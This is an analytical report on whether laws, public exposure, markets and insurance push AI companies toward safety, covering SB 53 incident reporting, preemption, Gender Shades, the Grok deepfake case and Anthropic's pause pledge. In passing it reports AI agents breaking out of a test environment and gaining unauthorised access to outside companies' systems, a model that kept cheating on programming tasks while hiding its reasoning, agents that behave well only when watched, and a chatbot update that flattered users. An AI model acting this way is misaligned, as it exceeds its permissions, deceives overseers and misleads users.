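The fourth event resembles what happened at Hugging Face in July 2026. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined whether OpenAI had to report that break-in under the California, New York or Illinois laws, which all define a critical safety incident in the same way. Nobody was injured, so only the deception clause could apply. The agents had broken out of their test environment, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this from OpenAI or had only used every available means to solve the task. The test was designed to measure hacking ability, not deception, so the condition about the test's purpose was arguably met. Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition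 was the hardest to satisfy, because an attack that does limited damage is far less severe than one that kills 50 people.

California's officials reached the same conclusion. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold". According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, SB 53 also did not cover other incidents that became public over the summer, in which agents from Anthropic and Meta had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems. Later in August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

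Arnold and Llerena argue that the definition defeats the purpose of reporting. Officials would already know about an attack that killed 50 people, but they often can't tell whether a model deceived its developer without the details a report would contain. Arnold and Llerena would have companies report thefts of weights and losses of control even when nobody is hurt, along with other unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards. A basic report under SB 53 needs only the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, so a lower threshold would add little work for companies.

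They also warn that a reporting duty can discourage investigation. A company that must report only what its risk assessments find can report less by looking less carefully, unless a rule sets a minimum for those assessments. SB 53 is partly open to this problem. It requires developers to send summaries of "any" assessment of risks from internal use, so a developer that does little assessment has little to report. But the developer's published framework must explain how it assesses those risks, and the developer could face a penalty for not following what it published.

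### Who sees the reports

The public will not see individual reports under either system. The EU's AI Office and national regulators must keep companies' confidential information secret. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), collects them through a web portal and promises confidentiality. Officials may pass the reports to legislators, the governor and the federal government. Beginning in January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly summary without company names.

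Outsiders therefore can't tell how many reports California has received, if any. Even Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible Assembly committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A low count in the first summary would be hard to interpret, because companies may have had few serious incidents, they may have failed to report them, or the definition may have excluded most of them.

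Secrecy also weakens deterrence. A company that files a confidential report avoids bad publicity, which makes it more willing to be honest with the state but gives it less reason to prevent incidents. California's chatbot law instead requires figures that parents and reporters will be able to read.

### Federal preemption

Congress could override much of this state legislation by passing a federal law on the same subject, which is called preemption. The Senate rejected one broad preemption proposal by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws it considered onerous. Such an order can make a law expensive for a state to keep, but it can't repeal the law.

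The White House asked Congress for legislation in March 2026. Its plan would bar states from regulating AI development but let them enforce general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The plan would clearly override SB 53 but mostly preserve the consumer laws behind the states' suits against OpenAI.

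A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would trade state rules for federal ones. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the bill would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, but not how people use it. In return, large frontier developers would need an independent audit every six months and could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation of SB 53. Preemption would therefore not necessarily reduce legal pressure over future risks, although the federal duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that says the draft does too little about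 the dangers of advanced AI.

Congress had not passed a law requiring companies to audit and report AI harms by the beginning of December 2026. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that voters seem to want action on AI, that it is still unclear what the new majority will do, and that states may move faster.

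### Enacted duties and enforced duties

On paper, legal pressure has shifted towards future risks. Before 2025, no US state required a developer to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes, but three have now passed laws requiring one. The two most ambitious schemes for auditing AI discrimination, in Colorado and the EU, have been dropped or delayed by more than a year. Among present-day harms, chatbot safety is the main exception to this shift.

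Much less has changed in enforcement.

| Law | Main duty | Start | Enforcement by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Explain adverse decisions and offer human review | January 2027 | Court order delays it |
| EU high-risk rules | Check for bias, document systems, report incidents | December 2027 and August 2028 | Not yet possible |
| Take It Down Act, removal duty | Remove intimate images within 48 hours | May 2026 | FTC can seek penalties |
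| California's chatbot law | Respond to suicidal users; report yearly from July 2027 | January 2026 | Injured users can sue |
| EU systemic-risk rules | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents | August 2025 | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | January 2026 | One public accusation; no known penalty |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53, with faster reports | January 2027 | Not yet possible |
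| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to SB 53, with yearly audits | Audits from 2028 | No audits due yet |

Companies may obey a law that nobody has enforced because their lawyers plan for possible penalties. But SB 53 is a poor test of this, because most of the companies it covers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. The legislature acknowledged this in the act and justified the law by the uneven quality of developers' reports. The clearest sign that the law changes behaviour would be a developer improving its tests or keeping a commitment it would otherwise have dropped, but outsiders could not easily see either.

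### The weight of older laws

Older civil-rights, privacy and consumer laws still put more pressure on most companies than the frontier statutes do, partly because they apply to far more companies. Federal employment discrimination law covers nearly all employers with 15 or more workers, including those that don't use AI, while only a few developers have trained a model large enough for SB 53 to apply.

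Companies have also paid much more under older laws. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion to settle a face recognition suit that Texas had brought under a biometric privacy law passed long before ChatGPT was released. To obtain the same amount under SB 53, California would have to prove 1,400 violations and win the maximum penalty of $1 million for each.

Some of these cases have forced companies to change their practices. In 2023 the FTC used its general power over unfair business practices to ban the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security, after the company's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over claims that its lending model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. The settlement also required Earnest to test its models for unfair results,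 a form of bias audit. Massachusetts reached the settlement under existing law, three months after the federal government had turned against disparate impact.

The newer laws partly rely on the older ones. Colorado's replacement law requires no bias tests, but it confirms that both the company that develops a system and the company that uses it can be liable under the state's existing discrimination law, in proportion to their fault. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the law also voids contracts that would shield either company from liability for its own discrimination. A vendor can therefore no longer make its customers pay for its part in a biased decision. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the law's notices to rejected applicants resemble those under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970.

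California has also applied older law to future risks. Its suit over the Hugging Face break-in relies at least partly on public nuisance, a centuries-old doctrine, although the state's attorney general is also the only official who can enforce SB 53. If the break-in was not a reportable incident under SB 53, nuisance law may be the stronger basis for a case.

These laws have limits. Federal law does not allow punitive damages for disparate impact, so an employer that loses may owe little more than back pay and legal fees. Privacy and consumer cases often take years, and most begin only after someone has complained. None of these laws requires a developer to test whether a model can help make a pathogen, or to report the results to the state. The frontier statutes, though weak, require more of companies on that danger than consumer law does.

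## Whether public exposure changes what companies do

Researchers and reporters can pressure a company by naming it and publishing what its product does, without a lawsuit or a new law. In the best-documented AI case, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph.

### The Gender Shades audit

IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, all sold such software to other businesses. The usual test photographs were poorly suited to finding differences between groups because 80% of the people in one collection and 86% in another had lighter skin. So Buolamwini and Gebru assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. About 45% of the members were women and 46% had darker skin.

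All three programs misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men but between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women. Random guessing would have been wrong half the time.

Each company received the results in December 2017, in a version that named none of them. The New York Times reported the findings and named the companies in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its software 66 days after the private notice, and Microsoft and Megvii did so about 190 days after the notice.

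Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added two companies the first audit had not named, Amazon and the small face recognition company Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Same error, August 2018 | Error on all faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
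| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

In August 2018 Amazon and Kairos did about as badly on darker-skinned women as the three named companies had done in 2017. If general progress in the field had caused the named companies' improvement, Amazon should have improved too, since it had at least as much money and talent as IBM. Raji and Buolamwini think naming several rivals at once also helped, because a company that did nothing would look worse once the others had improved.

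The comparison has weaknesses. The comparison group was only two companies, Amazon and Kairos, and nobody had run this test on them in 2017, so they may have improved from an even worse start. Amazon had also received bad publicity. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union reported that Amazon's software had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police photographs, although that test involved identifying people rather than guessing their gender.

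The companies may also have improved more on this test than in real use. Raji and Buolamwini did not give them the photographs, but the first paper explained how to collect a similar set. IBM collected one and claimed an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, counting only the answers to which its program gave a confidence score of at least 99%. Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer and found an error rate of 17%.

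After an audit, companies may fix only the fault it identified. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task on which researchers had publicly tested them. In 2019 a US government laboratory tested 189 programs, many of which check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

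The fix also gave the three named companies a better product to sell, as their error rates across all faces fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. A company has less reason to fix a fault if the repair makes its product worse or more expensive. A repair can also harm other people, as it did when IBM built a more varied collection of faces from Flickr photographs without asking the people in them.

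The companies went further in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until Congress regulated the technology. Two years later, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw gender classification. The protests explain the timing of the 2020 decisions better than *Gender Shades*, a two-year-old audit by then, although civil rights groups and shareholders had cited it in their demands.

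Twitter also gave up a biased feature after public criticism. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), outside researchers and Twitter's own staff found that its photo-cropping program favoured white faces. Twitter admitted the problem and stopped using the program for most previews. It lost very little by doing so, because it could show the whole photograph instead.

### Public incident databases

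Buolamwini and Gebru looked for a fault they suspected, but most AI harms become public one at a time, usually in the news. Three public databases collect the reports.

Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and modelled it on aviation accident reporting. Journalists, researchers and ordinary users submit incidents, and editors review each one. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) works similarly. According to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), it also covers broader matters such as environmental damage and misleading marketing. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that both databases draw mainly on news and trade media. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a third monitor, which uses software to group news reports and to separate incidents, in which AI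 has done harm, from hazards, in which it could do harm.

Allmendinger and colleagues had gathered 9,001 separate incidents by September 2026 for their study of securities filings. Of these, 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor and 2,872 from the other two databases combined. The AI Incident Database held 1,130 incidents at the end of 2024, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025).

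An event can count as an AI incident even if the system did not malfunction. In September 2026 the home page *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* showed entry 1697, about a former police officer in California who had reportedly used a licence plate reading system to track a woman he was seeing.

Harms that never reach the press are mostly missing from AIAAIC's incident records. Its definition, as quoted in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), covers only an event that "becomes public". When a chatbot tells a student to die, reporters have a victim and a transcript. A lending program that slightly overcharges a million people may never make the news, although the total harm could be larger.

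Even when a regulator publishes an AI system's error, AI incident databases may not include it. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) describes a search of financial regulators' websites that found 20 trading errors by AI systems since 2010. None of them appeared in any of four AI incident databases.

Exposure also requires knowing which company to blame. Allmendinger and colleagues classed 3,828 incidents as malicious use of AI, such as scams and deepfakes. For 1,706 of these (45%), the records list no company that provided or deployed the system. The incident databases also overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, because the press writes about them more.

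Records of past harm capture future risks even less well. The OECD monitor can list these risks as hazards, but that category is so broad that its software included a proposal for a global limit on the speed of AI progress, because the proposal concerned a plausible future harm. A count of hazards therefore includes attempts to prevent harm, and it may rise simply because newspapers are writing more about the subject.

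There is little evidence that the incident databases change what companies do. A 2025 study by Rao and colleagues, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, compared recorded incidents with model cards and found that developers paid little attention to fraud and manipulation. But companies have made changes after a particular story drew enough attention, as Snap did in April 2023 when it added safeguards to its My AI chatbot.

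### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The research group AI Forensics examined posts from December 25 to January 1 and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. Of those images, 81% showed people who appeared to be women and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The 2% figure is rough because Google's Gemini model judged the ages.

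X at first treated this as a problem with its users. In a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), it said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. On January 5 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, asked X to explain by January 9 what it was doing to protect people. On the day of the deadline, X let only paying subscribers generate images through Grok's public account. The British government objected that this turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

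Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12. Mann (2026) explains in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* that the regulator can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to cut off a site's advertisers and payment providers or to block the site in Britain. On January 14 X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The restriction also covered paying subscribers.

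X therefore changed the product within about three weeks of the first wave of images, before any regulator had fined it over them. But governments were also putting pressure on the company. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok by January 11. The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports that the European Commission had ordered X to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Prime Minister Keir Starmer had called the images "disgusting" and "unlawful", according to Gamereactor's *Ofcom escalates Grok probe*, and ministers were talking about restricting the whole platform. The press reports brought in regulators within days, and X probably responded to both the publicity and the regulators.

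The change was also incomplete. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated material still on Grok's platform.

A regulator can keep questioning a company after press attention has moved on. Ofcom (2026) was still giving updates on its Grok investigation in mid-October. By then X had also submitted to Ofcom the first of its quarterly reports on how it handles suspected hate and terrorist content. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom remained concerned about this content, although X had sped up its moderation.

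### Share prices after AI incidents

Bad publicity should worry managers more if it lowers the value of their company. Economists measure this with event studies, which compare a share's return after some news with the return they would have expected from the movement of the whole market. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *βR*<sub>m</sub>).

Here *R* is the share's return, *R*<sub>m</sub> is the market's return, and *α* and *β* describe how the share usually moves with the market. Suppose *α* is zero and *β* is 1.2. If the market rises 1% on the day of an AI failure, the share should rise 1.2%. If the share falls 0.8% instead, the abnormal return is −2%. Researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over several days.

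Song, Deng and Wang (2024, *Are companies better off with AI?*) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' value. A large sample is necessary because share prices are noisy. If unrelated news typically moves a share by 2% a day, a 0.5% drop after one incident can't be distinguished from ordinary movement. Averaging over 120 separate incidents reduces the noise to about 0.18% (2% divided by the square root of 120), so an average drop of 0.5% would stand out.

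*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) found a much larger average abnormal loss after AI incidents, 21%, but covered only five American financial companies. One collapse could produce this average, for example, if one company lost 85% and the other four lost 5% each. The study also found that other financial companies lost 0.13% over three days.

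According to Allmendinger and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues found in 2026 that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed the risk. Investors may have allowed for the risk in advance. If so, a general warning in a securities filing limits the fall in a company's share price when an incident later becomes public, even if the company does nothing to reduce the risk.

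The usual cost of bad news may be too small to matter to the largest companies. *Signalling ESG Misconduct* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit, 2026) examined 44,859 news items about environmental, social and governance misconduct, most of which had nothing to do with AI. The resulting losses in market value were as high as $89.78 million, which is less than 0.01% of the value of a $1 trillion company.

Investors can also react strongly to a mistake that hurts nobody. In February 2023 an advertisement showed Google's chatbot Bard making an error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Investors were worried that Google was falling behind in AI. A fall in the share price therefore reflects how much investors think an incident will cost the company, which may have little to do with how much harm it does.

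### Exposing risks that have no victim yet

In the Grok case, anyone could see the images and understand the harm. A dangerous-capability test produces a score, such as the share of virology questions a model answers correctly, and most readers can't tell whether the score is alarming. Developers and testers also have good reason to withhold the details, because a full account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone make one.

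Public criticism plausibly led xAI to publish safety test results for Grok 4. xAI released the model in July 2025 without a system card, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company in public. In August it published a card that included tests of the model's knowledge of biology and its hacking ability. But xAI had also just signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which could explain the decision too. There is no well-documented case of a developer withdrawing a model because an outsider published a result on weapons or loss of control.

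Employees can reveal risks that outsiders cannot test. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, resigned within hours of each other. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A few days later the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, threatening them with the loss of shares they had already earned. Within a week OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from the promise. This made it easier for former employees to raise concerns later, but OpenAI also disbanded the team that Sutskever and Leike had led.

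The link between resignation and change is weaker in a more recent case. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, days before Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Nothing public shows that Coxon's departure prompted Anthropic's commitment. A more likely reason is that both companies had spent the summer dealing with break-ins by their own AI agents.

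Investors disliked the idea of a slower industry. On the Monday after the essay appeared, Nvidia's shares fell 3.3% and those of Micron and Sandisk about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). These companies sell chips and memory and do not train frontier models, so the falls probably reflected fears of lower spending on computers. Some analysts told ABC News that renewed scrutiny of AI was a risk to the whole market (*How important is AI to the stock market?*, 2026). If a warning about future risks lowers share prices because investors expect a slowdown, it gives companies a reason not to slow down.

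An employee letter about a specific project has changed a company's policy. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and some resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. Google could meet the demand on its own, and it needed to keep its engineers. It removed the promise from its AI principles in February 2025.

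None of the leading developers paused in response to the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, had incorporated xAI earlier the same month.

Whistleblower protections are meant to make employees who raise concerns less dependent on their employer's tolerance. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to stop punishing staff who speak up and to give them an anonymous way to do so. OpenAI later published its full whistleblowing policy, after the press reported on its restrictive agreements.

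California's SB 53 turned some of these requests into law. Since January 2026 it has barred frontier developers from retaliating against staff who report a substantial danger of catastrophe. The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may have to rely on older laws. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever uses it monthly updates on what they have done in response. No disclosure under SB 53 is publicly known to have changed a model or delayed its release, though an internal report could have done so without the public hearing of it.

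Company rankings have led to some new disclosure. For the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers contacted developers directly and offered to count what they disclosed. Developers released information they had not previously made public on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. The researchers did not test whether the models became safer. There is even less evidence that the Future of Life Institute's safety index has changed what companies do. No company is known to have responded to a low grade by producing a plan for controlling superhuman AI.

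## Whether customers, insurers and investors pay for safety

Companies also fix faults that cost them sales, even without a lawsuit, a law or a scandal. Many AI safety precautions make the product better, so customers will pay for them. Other precautions protect people who never buy the product, and a company that takes them may lose business to a rival that doesn't.

### Safety as product quality

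A bank that rents an AI model for customer service wants the model to follow instructions, keep account details private and never insult anyone. Mistakes can cost the bank money. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars because the chatbot on its website had given wrong information about bereavement fares. Business customers also worry about leaks. Samsung banned its staff from using ChatGPT in 2023 after engineers pasted confidential code into it. A few months later, OpenAI began selling a business version of ChatGPT with a promise not to train its models on customers' data.

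Reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the main techniques for making chatbots useful, came out of safety research. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The company then made models trained this way the default for its customers.

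An employee of one developer said that evaluations often happen only if they help to sell the product. This incentive may explain why companies that sell mainly to businesses lead on transparency. According to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and xAI in June 2026 largely because it had focused on business customers early. But those customers may have cared more about how well its models write code than about how safe they are.

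Some work on future risks also has commercial value. A company that lets an AI agent handle its accounts needs the agent to stay within its permissions, and the methods that achieve this may help developers keep control of more capable agents. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* treats rogue AI as an operational risk that grows as agents gain access to real systems. He says it could hurt investors through legal liability, security costs, slower deployments and lost trust among business customers.

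Developers have a similar reason to protect a model's weights, since a thief could offer the same model at a lower price. But a thief could also use the model to attack other people, so the developer's own losses justify only part of the security that society needs.

A filter that blocks help with biological weapons does nothing for a customer such as a bank, and may annoy a biologist by blocking a harmless question. In 2025 Anthropic reported that an experimental version of its filter raised computing costs by 23.7% and made its model refuse an additional 0.38% of ordinary requests. A later version added only about 1% to computing costs. Research can therefore make a precaution cheap enough to keep even when customers don't ask for it.

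Customers can reward only the safety they can observe. A software company will notice if a coding agent fakes its test results, but not if the agent behaves well only while people are watching. In 2025 OpenAI researchers penalised a model for reasoning openly about cheating on programming tasks, and it learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. A developer that trained away only the misbehaviour its customers complained about might similarly end up with fewer complaints but a problem that is harder to find.

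Some customers prefer the less safe product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and said it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August, so many people protested that it soon brought the model back for paying users.

### Tsoy's model of safety spending

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out how much companies would spend on preventing ordinary AI errors if they cared only about profit. In his model, one provider sells access to a language model, and several competing firms build it into their products. For example, if a travel agency's chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency loses customers or pays a penalty, but the provider loses nothing directly.

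Each firm's cost per unit of output is

*a* + *b* / *n*<sup>*β*</sup>,

where *n* is the effective amount of safety training data, *a* is the unit cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* reflects how expensive errors are, and *β* reflects how quickly training reduces them. Suppose *b* is $10 and *β* is 0.5. With 10,000 training examples, errors add $10 / √10,000, or 10 cents, to the cost of each unit. With 40,000 examples they add 5 cents, and with 160,000 they add 2.5 cents. Each halving takes four times as much data.

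Both the provider and the firms can add data. The provider's data improve the model for every firm but fit each firm's work less well, so *x* examples from the provider count as only *x*<sup>*ρ*</sup>, where *ρ* is between 0 and 1. First the provider decides how much safety training to do. Each firm then negotiates its fee, decides how much training to add, and chooses how much to produce.

A firm adds data until another example costs as much as it saves. If *λ* is the price of an example and *A* is the amount by which the firm's profit rises when its unit cost falls by one, this happens when

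*n* = (*βbA* / *λ*)<sup>1/(1+*β*)</sup>.

An agency with lower costs can take bookings from its rivals, so part of its gain from a safer chatbot comes at their expense. Each firm ignores its rivals' losses and so does more safety training than would maximise the industry's combined profit. With five firms, *β* at 0.5 and moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas give about 76% more effective data than the amount that would maximise that profit.

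This extra training is not necessarily excessive for society. In the same example, firms train slightly less than would maximise market welfare, which is the sum of consumers' benefits from the product and firms' profits. That measure excludes the harm that errors do to consumers. Stronger competition can also reduce training, because each firm sells less and so saves less from a safer model.

The provider may underinvest because it recovers its spending only through fees, and bargaining gives it only part of what its customers save. Suppose it receives half of those savings and *ρ* is 0.5. If customers pay by subscription and still add their own training data, the provider collects about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. Customers would gain if they all paid it to do more, but each negotiates its own fee after the provider has chosen how much to train. With enough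 customers, though, the provider may collect so much data that they don't need to add any.

Tsoy also considers a legal minimum for safety training. In his model, a minimum never reduces safety training, but a strict one lowers the provider's profits and could drive it out of the market.

The economic model is theoretical, with identical firms and no data on what real companies spend. It covers only errors that decrease predictably with more data, which excludes catastrophic risks. Its formula suggests why the encouraging result about competition would not extend to those risks. If someone uses the AI model to attack strangers who can't recover anything from the travel agency or the provider, the attack adds nothing to either company's costs. For that harm *b* is zero, and a company that only wants profit does no training to prevent it. The same applies to present-day harms whose victims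 can't make anyone pay.

### What insurers need to price a risk

Insurance could make developers pay regular premiums for the risk of harming other people. An insurer that has to compensate victims would charge a careless developer more, but it first has to estimate how often accidents happen and how much they cost, and know whether many customers could have losses at once.

Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. The insurer expects to pay $100 million in total. If the losses are independent, it will usually pay between $80 million and $120 million. But if all the businesses use the same AI model and a single fault causes all of them to lose money, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. The average payment is the same, but the insurer needs access to more than 80 times as much money to cover a bad year.

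Insurers have started to exclude AI losses from ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard forms for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest exclusion removes cover for injury and property damage as well as for harms such as defamation. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including those that protect company directors. In November that year, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use its own.

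An exclusion may make a wealthy company more careful, because the company has to pay any claims itself. It has less effect on a small company that could never pay, and it leaves that company's victims with nothing to collect.

Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered cover for AI systems that underperform, and in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing a policy from the start-up Armilla for losses caused by faulty chatbots. An insurer can test a chatbot in advance and pay out if, for example, the share of correct answers later falls from 95% to 85%. Insurers have no equivalent measure of the chance that a model will help cause a pandemic. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it could face lawsuits over harm from its models and might not have adequate insurance.

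### When insurance makes companies more careful

Insurance can also make companies careless, a problem called moral hazard. The judgment-proof company in the earlier example skipped a $1 million precaution that would have cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 3% to 1%.

Suppose the law makes this company buy full insurance, and the insurer charges exactly the expected loss. The premium is $3 million without the precaution and $1 million with it, so spending $1 million on the precaution saves the company $2 million in premiums. But if the insurer can't tell whether the company has taken the precaution, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the company has no financial reason to take it.

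The company would not choose to buy this policy, because the premium and the precaution together cost $2 million. Without insurance or the precaution, it expects to lose only $1.2 million (3% of its $40 million in assets).

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. He works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research. His first condition is that something already makes companies too careless, since otherwise insurers have nothing to correct. He finds less room for improvement in small risks and accidents that hurt a product's own buyers, because customers already demand safety there. Insurance therefore has the most to add in catastrophes that hurt outsiders, which is where Tsoy's model offers the least.

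Trout finds several causes of carelessness among frontier developers. They are racing for market share, and some may be judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay the full damages a court might award. Safety research is expensive upfront, and much of its benefit goes to competitors. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident.

The second condition is that insurers must be able to reduce the risk. They can inspect a company, base its premium on its risk, make it pay the first part of any loss, or refuse cover unless it follows a safety standard. Some pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws. But insurers that compete for customers may charge too little, and some have encouraged policyholders to fill in checklists or hide information. Whether insurers succeed in reducing risk depends on the type of risk, the company that buys the policy, the insurer and the market's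 structure.

Trout wants the law to require frontier AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks, and wants a single specialised insurer to cover them, preferably a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders). Each developer in a mutual would help pay for the others' accidents, which would give it a reason to want them inspected. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurance company that it owns, because the risk would stay with the developer. He does not expect such an arrangement to appear without government action.

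After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities set up a mutual insurer and a separate organisation that inspects their nuclear plants, and the inspectors' ratings came to affect the premiums. The inspectors knew a lot about how reactors fail, but AI developers still can't measure some of the dangers an insurer would want to check for.

Even a good insurer would run out of money in the worst cases. Dean Ball imagined a cyberattack that causes $5 trillion in damage, while US property and casualty insurers together hold roughly $1 trillion beyond what they have set aside for claims. An insurance mandate could make developers pay for more of the risk of catastrophe, but not all of it.

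### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Competition encourages safety measures that customers pay for, but it makes other precautions harder to maintain. A frontier developer that delays a model for safety reasons loses sales to its rivals.

The original version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to pause training temporarily if its models advanced faster than its ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic dropped this unconditional promise in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

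Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the less careful ones would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do research on the most advanced models, which might make the world less safe. The policy says that "this situation has not yet arisen", so Anthropic abandoned the pledge because of a disadvantage it expected but had not yet experienced.

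In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three other reasons. The first was that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger level. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but passing was not enough to show that they were dangerous. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished.

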